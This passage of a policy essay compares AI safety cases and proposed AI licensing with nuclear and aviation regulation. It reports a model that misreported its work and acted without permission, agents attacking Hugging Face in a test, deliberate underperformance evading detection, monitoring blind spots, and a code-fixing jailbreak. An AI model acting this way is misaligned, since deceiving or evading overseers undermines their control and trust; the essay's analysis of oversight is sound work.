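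Claim 5 shows how much this matters. If, to use invented figures, a misaligned model makes 20 attempts and monitoring has an independent 10% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching at least one is 88%. But if monitoring has a blind spot that covers every attempt of that kind, repeated attempts don't raise the chance of detection.

The argument has other weak points. Anthropic admits that deliberate underperformance by a model is hard to detect, and it treats that danger separately from the rest of claim 5. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic became less confident that misaligned models would be easy to spot. The inability argument in claim 4 will become less convincing as models improve. Claim 7 has the completeness problem that the NRC recognised for reactors, because careful thought about eight dangers is only limited evidence that there are no others.

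Anthropic rates each risk in words. For known misalignment, the likelihood is high, the expected harm is low, and the chance of failing to prevent it is low. Multiplying these ratings gives about one in 100 if each "low" means one in 10, or about one in 10,000 if each means one in 100. By the standard Anthropic set in 2024, the argument is fairly clear and partly checkable, but the ratings do not set an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

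The Risk Report also differs from a safety case in its timing. Nuclear plant operators have to present their safety case before each new stage, while the Risk Report assesses models that Anthropic already had. It is closer to a periodic review, which is valuable but comes too late to inform the decision to train those models.

The report's section on chemical and biological weapons describes a lapse that matters to anyone who assesses safeguards from documents. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block dangerous exchanges, and it first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reports that the classifiers were off for 133 million chats with contractors until April 2026. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the danger was probably smaller too. But a safety case that assumed the classifiers were always on would have been wrong for 11 months.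 Developers have to test whether a safeguard is running as well as whether it works.

Anthropic disclosed this itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits the company with voluntarily revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming. The blogger found Anthropic's document moderately reassuring overall, assuming the company had not left out the worst.

### What outside reviewers can check

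*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reporting in October 2026 and questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. These judgements are compatible, because a reviewer might think that present models are too limited to cause a catastrophe, whatever she thinks of Anthropic's reasoning about hidden misalignment. But the quality of the argument in a safety case matters even when the conclusion is right, because the developer will want to reuse the argument for a more capable model.

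A review is worth more if the reviewer has seen the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, lists what Anthropic gave METR: a version of the report with five passages missing from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where a conclusion depended on nonpublic evidence. Reviewing this material is much better than reviewing the public text alone, but other experts still have to take those conclusions on trust.

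In November, METR published a separate study, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic removed a lot of material from the study, and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it is much less of an obstacle in an industry where a regulator can read everything in confidence.

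### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI has moved towards writing safety cases for model training. Its guidelines of 28 September 2026 called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and structured safety documentation the minimum for continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines do not cover internal use or public release (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

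The most interesting part concerns who judges the argument. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, the process has several steps:

1. The team that wants to train the model writes the safety argument.
2. A member of another team writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent view of the risk.
3. The training team has to reply to the dissent.
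4. Senior leaders review the argument. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.

The dissent is a practical remedy for confirmation bias and resembles the countercase that some safety engineers recommend. The vetoes also go further than OpenAI's 2023 framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group could only advise the company's leadership. Under these guidelines, the head of safety alone could stop a training run.

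The guidelines also say that if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI should be ready to pause all affected training. The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety argument, and OpenAI takes this into account when it assesses that person's performance. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors should get enough access to verify them. OpenAI was reportedly still putting these measures into practice in September.

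Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the company's commercial interests could influence all of them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would ideally also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not concentrated at one level of management. He thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubted that they would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

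Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced. It said its judgements about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, but the wording doesn't specify how often this happens. Outsiders would need to read one of the safety cases to know whether it is a full argument or closer to the structured documentation OpenAI had described as the minimum.

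Some outsiders will at least be able to examine related evidence. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that OpenAI invited in as assessors, is sending a team of six for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the four claims that the team will assess:

- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covertly working against their developers' intentions.
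- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims depend on each other much as Anthropic's do. A clean record during internal use is good evidence only if OpenAI could have detected an attempt. But here an outside organisation will test the claims, which makes the exercise more like the independent review that a safety case needs.

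Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These terms are a fair compromise for a voluntary arrangement, though an inspector with legal powers would not need the company's agreement.

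### Whether AI developers have borrowed only the name

Feakins and colleagues think that most AI work on safety cases lacks the discipline that makes them useful elsewhere. They point out that the early papers justify the idea by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That record is a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI only if AI researchers also adopt those industries' methods.

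Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that much of the AI literature on safety cases concentrates on the decision to release a finished model. Clymer and colleagues, for instance, focus on deployment, though they say their framework could be adapted to training. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case early in a system's development, so that it can influence the design, and maintain it until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and not because "when planes are tested they do not crash".

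A safety case of the older type for an AI model might begin before training. The developer would consider whether to leave material about dangerous pathogens out of the training data, or whether a new, more capable design is worth having if it makes the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also criticise proposals to write a separate safety case for each stage, such as one for early training, because decisions at one stage affect the dangers at the next.

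This criticism is largely right about the sketches. A model that passes its final tests might have learned only to pass them, and a record of how the developer trained it would help a reviewer judge whether it did. But even a careful record of design decisions would give less assurance than it does for an aircraft. An engineer who chooses a stronger bolt knows roughly how it will affect the wing, while an AI developer who removes documents from the training data, or changes what the model is rewarded for, often has to train and test the model to find out what difference this made. AI safety cases will therefore probably have to rely more on testing the finished system.

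OpenAI's guidelines partly meet the objection because they require an argument before training continues. But they apply to only one stage of training, and an argument about a whole system would have to connect that stage to the choice of data before it and the release after it.

Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to keep working on safety cases. They think the tests and arguments researchers have developed could form an important part of a better process. They fear "paper safety", in which a developer completes the document to confirm a decision it has already made.

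### Whether safety cases would change what companies do

Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to improve decisions by making hidden assumptions explicit. Staff and outside reviewers can then find mistakes they would miss in a list of test results. Developers know their models best, so it also makes sense for them to choose and explain the methods, especially when the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

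Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical. According to Feakins and colleagues, he argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people's beliefs less accurate) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A company that has to argue that its model is safe will tend to collect evidence that supports the argument. Without that requirement, it might say more openly that it does not know whether the model is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a good answer if companies write proper safety cases, but Greenblatt is worried about what they will write in practice.

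Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of models with much more dangerous abilities. If so, an honest developer of such a model would sometimes fail to produce a convincing safety case. It would then have to stop, perhaps for years, or accept a weaker argument. Competition makes the weaker argument attractive, particularly if the developer believes a less careful rival will go ahead anyway. A safety case can make this choice more visible, but someone still needs the authority and the will to reject a weak argument.

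OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which became public on the day the company published its guidelines, is some evidence that internal safety findings can stop a product. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission. These are good reasons to hold a model back on both safety and commercial grounds, since few customers want an assistant that lies about its work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The evidence would be stronger if an unconvincing safety case led a company to hold back a model that its customers were happy with.

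## How nuclear licensing works

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States writes its own safety analysis, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether the analysis is good enough. The NRC has five commissioners and a large expert staff.

Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first reactor to go from application to operation under a combined licence, the newer of the two main licensing routes. The plant's operator, Southern Nuclear Operating Company, first applied for a permit in August 2006 and received permission to load fuel in August 2022.

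### From application to licence

Southern began by applying for an early site permit, which settles whether a site is suitable before the applicant commits to a design. The applicant submits data on earthquakes, floods, weather and the people who live nearby, and looks for anything that would make an emergency plan unworkable. The NRC granted the permit after three years.

In March 2008 Southern applied for a combined licence, which covers construction and operation. The main document in any reactor application is the safety analysis report, which describes the design, the site, possible accidents, and the equipment meant to prevent them or limit the damage. A combined licence application must also list the inspections and tests the company will carry out during construction, and the results needed to pass, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. Southern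 chose the AP1000, a standard Westinghouse design that the NRC was certifying separately, so nobody had to argue about the basic design again at each site.

NRC staff check whether the proposed plant meets the regulations. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, also examines each application. For Vogtle, the committee reported in January 2011 and the staff finished their safety evaluation that August.

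Members of the public can contest an application before a licensing board, which has one lawyer and two technical experts. Five organisations raised three objections to Southern's application. The board agreed to consider one objection, and in May 2010 decided it in Southern's favour without a full hearing (NRC, *Memorandum and Order*, 2012).

The law also requires a hearing on matters that nobody contests. The commissioners held this hearing over two days in September 2011, with 49 witnesses from the NRC staff and 11 from Southern. They asked whether the staff's review was thorough enough to support its conclusions, rather than reviewing the application from scratch.

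The commissioners voted 4–1 in favour in February 2012, nearly four years after Southern applied for the licence. As a condition, they required Southern to inspect and test certain valves in the emergency cooling system (NRC, 2012). The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented. The Fukushima disaster in Japan had happened 11 months earlier, and he objected in *Chairman Gregory B. Jaczko, Dissenting* that nothing required Southern to apply the disaster's lessons before the reactors started. The regulator can still add requirements after granting a licence, and the next month the NRC ordered American operators, including Southern at the new Vogtle units, to prepare for a long loss of normal power and cooling.

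### Inspectors, fines and shutdowns

NRC construction inspectors had been at Vogtle since April 2010, when Southern was preparing the foundations under a limited permission. Before it could load fuel, Southern had to meet 398 requirements for inspections and tests. According to YCharts' *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step*, a copy of a company press release, Southern submitted documents for each requirement, and the NRC reviewed them all but inspected only selected parts of the plant. On 3 August 2022, ten and a half years after the commissioners' vote, the NRC (2022) authorised Southern to load fuel and begin operation.

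Resident inspectors, who are NRC employees with offices at the site, then monitor the plant. They can walk into the control room, read maintenance records and attend meetings. The NRC has traditionally kept at least two at each operating plant and reassigned them after at most seven years so that they would not grow too close to the people they inspected.

If a licensee breaks the rules, the NRC can fine it for each day of a violation, order changes, or suspend or revoke its licence. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty.

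The NRC's power to shut down a plant gives it much more leverage over the operator than its power to issue fines. Its largest fine for a reactor was $5.45 million, proposed in 2005 against the operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A 1,100-megawatt reactor the size of Vogtle 3 produces about $1 million of electricity a day if the price is $40 per megawatt-hour, so a six-day shutdown would cost more in lost sales than the record fine.

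### Permission to build before every question has an answer

The older, two-step route suits a new kind of reactor because the company can start building before finishing the design.

TerraPower is using this route for Kemmerer Unit 1 in Wyoming, which will be cooled by liquid sodium instead of water. It applied in March 2024, nobody asked to contest the application, and the NRC issued the construction permit on 9 March 2026. The NRC finished its review in 18 months instead of the planned 27, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*.

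The plant will pass heat from the sodium to molten salt, and one of the largest uncertainties is what happens if the two come into contact and react. TerraPower intends to design equipment that rules this out, or to show that only a negligible amount could mix, but needs more research to do either. The NRC made annual reports on that research a condition of the permit. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) states that the permit does not approve the design, and TerraPower still needs an operating licence before it can start the reactor.

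This arrangement lets the company take a financial risk without passing the safety risk to the public. If the research fails, TerraPower may own an expensive building that it cannot use. But the arrangement puts some pressure on the regulator, since it is harder to refuse a licence for a plant that has already cost billions of dollars.

Kemmerer was also the first power reactor application to take a fully risk-informed approach. TerraPower developed accident scenarios with a wide range of probabilities, worked out how the plant would respond to each, and used the results, along with defence in depth, to revise the design.

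### What "adequate protection" means

To license a reactor, the NRC needs reasonable assurance of "adequate protection", which Congress left undefined in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The NRC normally presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's regulations, but it can require more if it finds a danger that the regulations do not cover. The standard does not require certainty or zero risk.

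In 1987, in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC must ignore cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. Once a plant has reached that level, the NRC can consider cost before ordering further improvements. Suppose a new flood barrier would cost $200 million. If the plant isn't adequately protected without it, the operator has to build it or stop running the plant. If the plant is already adequately protected, the NRC generally has to show, before requiring the barrier, that it would make the public substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost.

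British law has no such threshold, and the operator's duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable continues throughout.

### The British licence, which requires a safety case

In Britain, every nuclear site licence from ONR carries the same 36 conditions, on matters from staff training to radioactive waste. They mostly require the operator to make and follow its own adequate arrangements, and don't prescribe particular equipment.

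The legal duty to have a safety case and keep it under review comes mainly from conditions 14, 15 and 23. The safety case must identify the limits within which the plant is safe, and the operator must stay within them.

Other conditions let ONR divide the work into stages. It can require an operator to get its consent before starting to build, moving to the next stage of construction, testing the plant or making a major modification. The operator requests consent by submitting a safety case for that stage, and ONR examines the parts it considers most important.

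The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licensed the Hinkley Point C site in November 2012, but the licence did not allow the operator to start building reactors. The operator needed separate consent to pour the first safety-related concrete, which ONR gave in March 2017. A weak safety case therefore delays the operator and costs it money long before there is any nuclear fuel on the site.

| | US, two licences | US, combined licence | Britain |
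|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company builds the reactor | Construction permit | Combined licence | Site licence, then ONR's consent to each stage it has specified |
| Before it loads fuel | Operating licence | NRC finding that the plant has met its acceptance criteria | ONR's consent, with a safety case for that stage |
| During operation | Resident inspectors, and NRC approval for significant changes | The same | ONR inspectors, periodic safety reviews, and consent for specified changes and restarts |

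In a safety case, the operator gives its reasons for thinking that the plant is safe, and the licensing requirement gives the regulator the power to reject them. The American safety analysis report has a similar role to the safety case, although the NRC prescribes its contents in much more detail. According to *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (King, 2025), the advisory committee's review of Kemmerer even covered "the adequacy of the overall safety case".

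### The push for faster licences

The NRC wrote most of its licensing rules for large reactors cooled by ordinary water. In 2019 Congress told it to write rules that would suit any reactor technology. Those rules, called Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026. Companies can choose them instead of the older routes (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, 2026). Part 53 relies more on risk analysis and on how a plant performs, and less on requirements for particular equipment. The NRC (2026) expects it to make licensing faster, simpler and cheaper.

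The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, also put more pressure on the NRC to work quickly. It lowered the hourly rate that developers of advanced reactors pay for NRC reviews, and it told the NRC to change its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order also calls for revised rules on almost everything the NRC does, with final versions due by November 2026. NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* reported that the administration wanted a "total and complete reform" of the agency.

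The NRC has finished some of these rules. Since August 2026 it has capped its fees for many reviews. If a review costs more than its cap for reasons that are not the applicant's fault, applicants and licence holders do not pay the difference. The NRC left the binding deadlines for final decisions to a later rule.

The NRC has set limits of 18, 12 or six months, depending on the complexity of the case, for contested hearings that open on or after 3 December 2026. The hearings will no longer wait for the staff's technical review to finish, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). That could save time, but opponents may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. At Vogtle, the contested part of the licence case ended in June 2010, more than a year before the staff completed their safety evaluation, so a faster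 hearing would probably not have led to an earlier licence.

A deadline can make a regulator drop useless work, but it can also tempt the regulator to approve an application it does not yet understand. In the Kemmerer review, NRC staff saved time partly by sending the agency's lawyers only the chapters that the staff considered riskiest. King, then the acting head of the staff, insisted that this did not shortcut any aspect of safety. The choice was sensible if the staff chose the right chapters, but outsiders will struggle to tell whether they did.

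### Whether the regulator makes its own judgement

A licence protects the public only if the regulator can reach a different conclusion from the company. The approval of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how this independence can fail. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor set off MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development.

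The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. The review also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees working for the FAA.

The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result catastrophic. At least four of the employees with delegated authority knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

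By contrast, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an essential part of it. The FAA's acting head had told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees to do all the work itself. He may well have been right that the FAA could not manage without delegation, but this doesn't explain why it failed to follow closely the most dangerous change to the aircraft.

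The FAA also acted too slowly on a sound risk estimate, a serious mistake that had little to do with delegation. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

The NRC does not let a reactor company's employees approve a plant on its behalf, but it depends heavily on information from the company. At Vogtle, Southern carried out the tests and the NRC checked a selection of the work. No regulator could realistically inspect every weld and cable, so it needs to be able to choose what to check, understand what it finds, and make unpopular decisions.

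The NRC has not always passed that last test. In late 2001, its staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse for an inspection because similar reactors had developed dangerous cracks. The operator wanted to wait until its planned refueling, and the NRC agreed to let the plant run until mid-February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that a desire to save the company money had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

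The NRC is also finding it harder to keep expert staff. It expected to have about 121 (7%) fewer people working directly on its main tasks in 2026 than in 2025, mainly because of voluntary departures. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes Commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". Trump had dismissed another commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

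The rule FedScoop describes lets applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. The Union of Concerned Scientists was among the critics, and some commenters feared the rule would weaken independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application itself and that its safety requirements had not changed. Reusing good data is reasonable in principle, but reviewers need enough expertise to notice when a result from a military test reactor does not apply to a commercial plant.

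### Whether licensing made nuclear power expensive

Joe Dominguez, chief executive of Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem when Trump signed the 2025 orders. He complained that companies were answering "silly questions, not the important ones".

The NRC's charges are too small to explain much of the cost. Its professional hourly rate is $337, or $154 for work on advanced reactors, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). A review that took 100,000 hours would cost about $34 million at the full rate. The two new Vogtle units were expected to cost $14 billion when the NRC approved them (Scheele, *NRC issues licenses for Southern's Vogtle project*, 2012), so such a review would have added about 0.25% to that cost. An operating reactor also pays an annual fee of $5.55 million, which is about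 64 cents per megawatt-hour for a reactor the size of Vogtle 3 that runs 90% of the time.

Delays and design changes can cost far more. A company that has spent $7 billion on a half-built plant at 6% interest loses $420 million for each year of delay. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that increasingly strict regulation had quadrupled the inflation-adjusted cost of an American plant between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. The NRC often changed its requirements during those years, especially after the Three Mile Island accident, so companies had to rebuild parts of plants they had already started. The combined licence, introduced in 1989, was partly an attempt to settle these requirements before construction.

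Vogtle offers some support for both sides. A 2009 rule on aircraft crashes contributed to a redesign of the AP1000's outer building, and the NRC did not certify the revised design until the end of 2011. But the project spent less than four years waiting for its licence and more than ten under construction before it could load fuel. Builders started before the detailed designs were complete, suppliers delivered faulty parts, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors*, a page by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, reported during construction that the cost had more than doubled. It also reported that two similar reactors in South Carolina, both licensed, were abandoned after nearly $10 billion of spending.

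The most detailed evidence for other causes comes from a 2020 study of American nuclear construction costs by Philip Eash-Gates, Jessika Trancik and colleagues. They found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of this. At recent plants, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

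These categories do not fully separate the effects of regulation from those of bad management. Some of the extra supervisors may have been there to produce records for the NRC, and a worker waiting for an inspector counts as unproductive. But South Korea also licenses its reactors, and a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering and colleagues reported that its construction costs fell over several decades while it repeatedly built similar designs. The Korean figures came from the industry, and some researchers distrust them. If they are even roughly right, a country can require a licence for every reactor without making each one more expensive than the last.

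## Proposals to license AI developers or models

An American company needs a licence to run a reactor, but not to train or release an AI model. Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and the heads of AI companies have proposed ways for a public authority to stop a dangerous model. Only some of these proposals would require the developer to get the authority's approval before going ahead, as nuclear licensing does.

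### What a government could license

A licence could cover a company, a training run, a release, or the outside evaluators who check a company's work. The regulator would examine something different in each case, and no single type of licence would cover everything.

| What needs a licence | What the regulator would examine | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Security, staff and procedures | A dangerous model from a well-run company |
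| A training run | The training plan, and results from earlier models | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| A release | The finished model and its safeguards | Harm during training, testing or internal use |
| The outside evaluator | Expertise and independence | A developer that ignores the evaluator's findings |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a licence required only for release would have come too late to prevent the attack. A licence for training would come early enough, but the regulator would have to judge a model that did not exist yet. Nuclear regulators handle a milder version of this problem by giving permission in stages. An AI regulator could do the same by approving a training run on condition that the developer stops at set points for tests, and deciding about release later.

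Licensing evaluators would interfere least with developers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for governments, suggests exploring this. Evaluators would have to certify that they were independent of AI developers. Because developers might seek out the least demanding evaluator, agencies could also rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in high-stakes cases.

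### From Altman's testimony to the 2025 bills

Sam Altman brought the idea to wide attention in May 2023, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. He also called for safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, and for independent audits. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

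Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues made a fuller argument that July in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wrote that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and that the abilities can spread quickly when someone steals, publishes or reproduces the model. They doubted that self-regulation would be enough and proposed safety standards, with registration and reporting to show the government what companies were doing. They also discussed licences as one of the stronger ways to enforce the standards.

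In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. To keep a licence, a company would have to manage risks, test its models before release and report incidents.

Altman later changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Hawley and Blumenthal kept pursuing legislation, and that September they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill was weaker than a licence because developers would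 have to take part in the programme but would not have to pass its tests.

### How the White House stopped two models without a licensing law

In June 2026 the US government stopped two models anyway. It imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on a Friday evening, and Anthropic had to shut them down. Access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

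The administration's reason was a jailbreak, a way around a model's refusals, that it had heard about from Amazon. According to thezvi in *AI #173*, the jailbreak consisted of giving Fable code and asking it to fix the code. Fable would then find security flaws that a user could exploit, although it would refuse a direct request to attack a server. Older models had easily found the same flaws in the demonstration. The government wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak before restoring access, but thezvi thought this was impossible without removing much of Fable's ability to program.

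That same month President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The government finished the testing framework by early August but kept it confidential, so the public does not know what standards it applies, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

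In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable, but wants published thresholds and fixed timelines. She points out that export-control rules have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. With a similar public threshold for AI, developers would know in advance whether they needed a review.

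A licensing law can protect developers as well as the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to apply published rules and give reasons for its decisions, which applicants can challenge in court. Anthropic had much less protection of this kind in June, when it had to negotiate with officials over a demand it may not have been able to meet.

### Who could block a model under the new proposals

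Anthropic published its *Advanced AI Framework* two days before the shutdown, together with an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would publish risk reports and hire independent evaluators. A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

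- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also listed ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to go to court for every remedy or barring it from acting on its own assessment of risk. Under the second restriction, government experts alarmed by a model could not block it if the developer and a qualified evaluator both considered it safe.

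In October 2026 Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model. CNA reported that the draft would bar every other department and official from suspending it. That provision would probably prevent a repeat of the June shutdown.

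Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, noted that the full draft was still unpublished on 23 October. He expected its effect to depend on details such as the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". For example, in early August OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber ability, and the company had not yet shown that its safeguards were sufficient. That uncertainty would have been enough to hold Astra back under a licence, whereas under Anthropic's draft the Commerce Department might have had to show a judge that a billion-dollar attack was imminent, which is hard to do before any criminal has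 used the model.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listing five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the pace of frontier development. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

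| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what grounds | What they could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | An agency, possibly only through a court | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Release and, in extreme cases, continued use |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Release or use |
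| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | Regulators | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that have outgrown the safeguards | Training, internal use and release |

The November proposal is the closest to a nuclear licence because it covers work done before any customer sees a model. But if a developer may start training once it has submitted its assessment, without waiting for approval, the regulator has to step in to stop it and so still carries much of the burden.

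Anthropic's position on state laws also changed over these months. In June it wanted Congress to override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. Its October draft would have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In November Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

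The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In the Senate, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks. Another proposal before Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems.

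### A speed limit for AI that builds AI

Amodei's proposed speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models develop their own successors. He thinks today's models cannot do this without people, but might be able to soon. Under his proposal, a significantly more capable new model could not work on improving future models for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exception for safety work.

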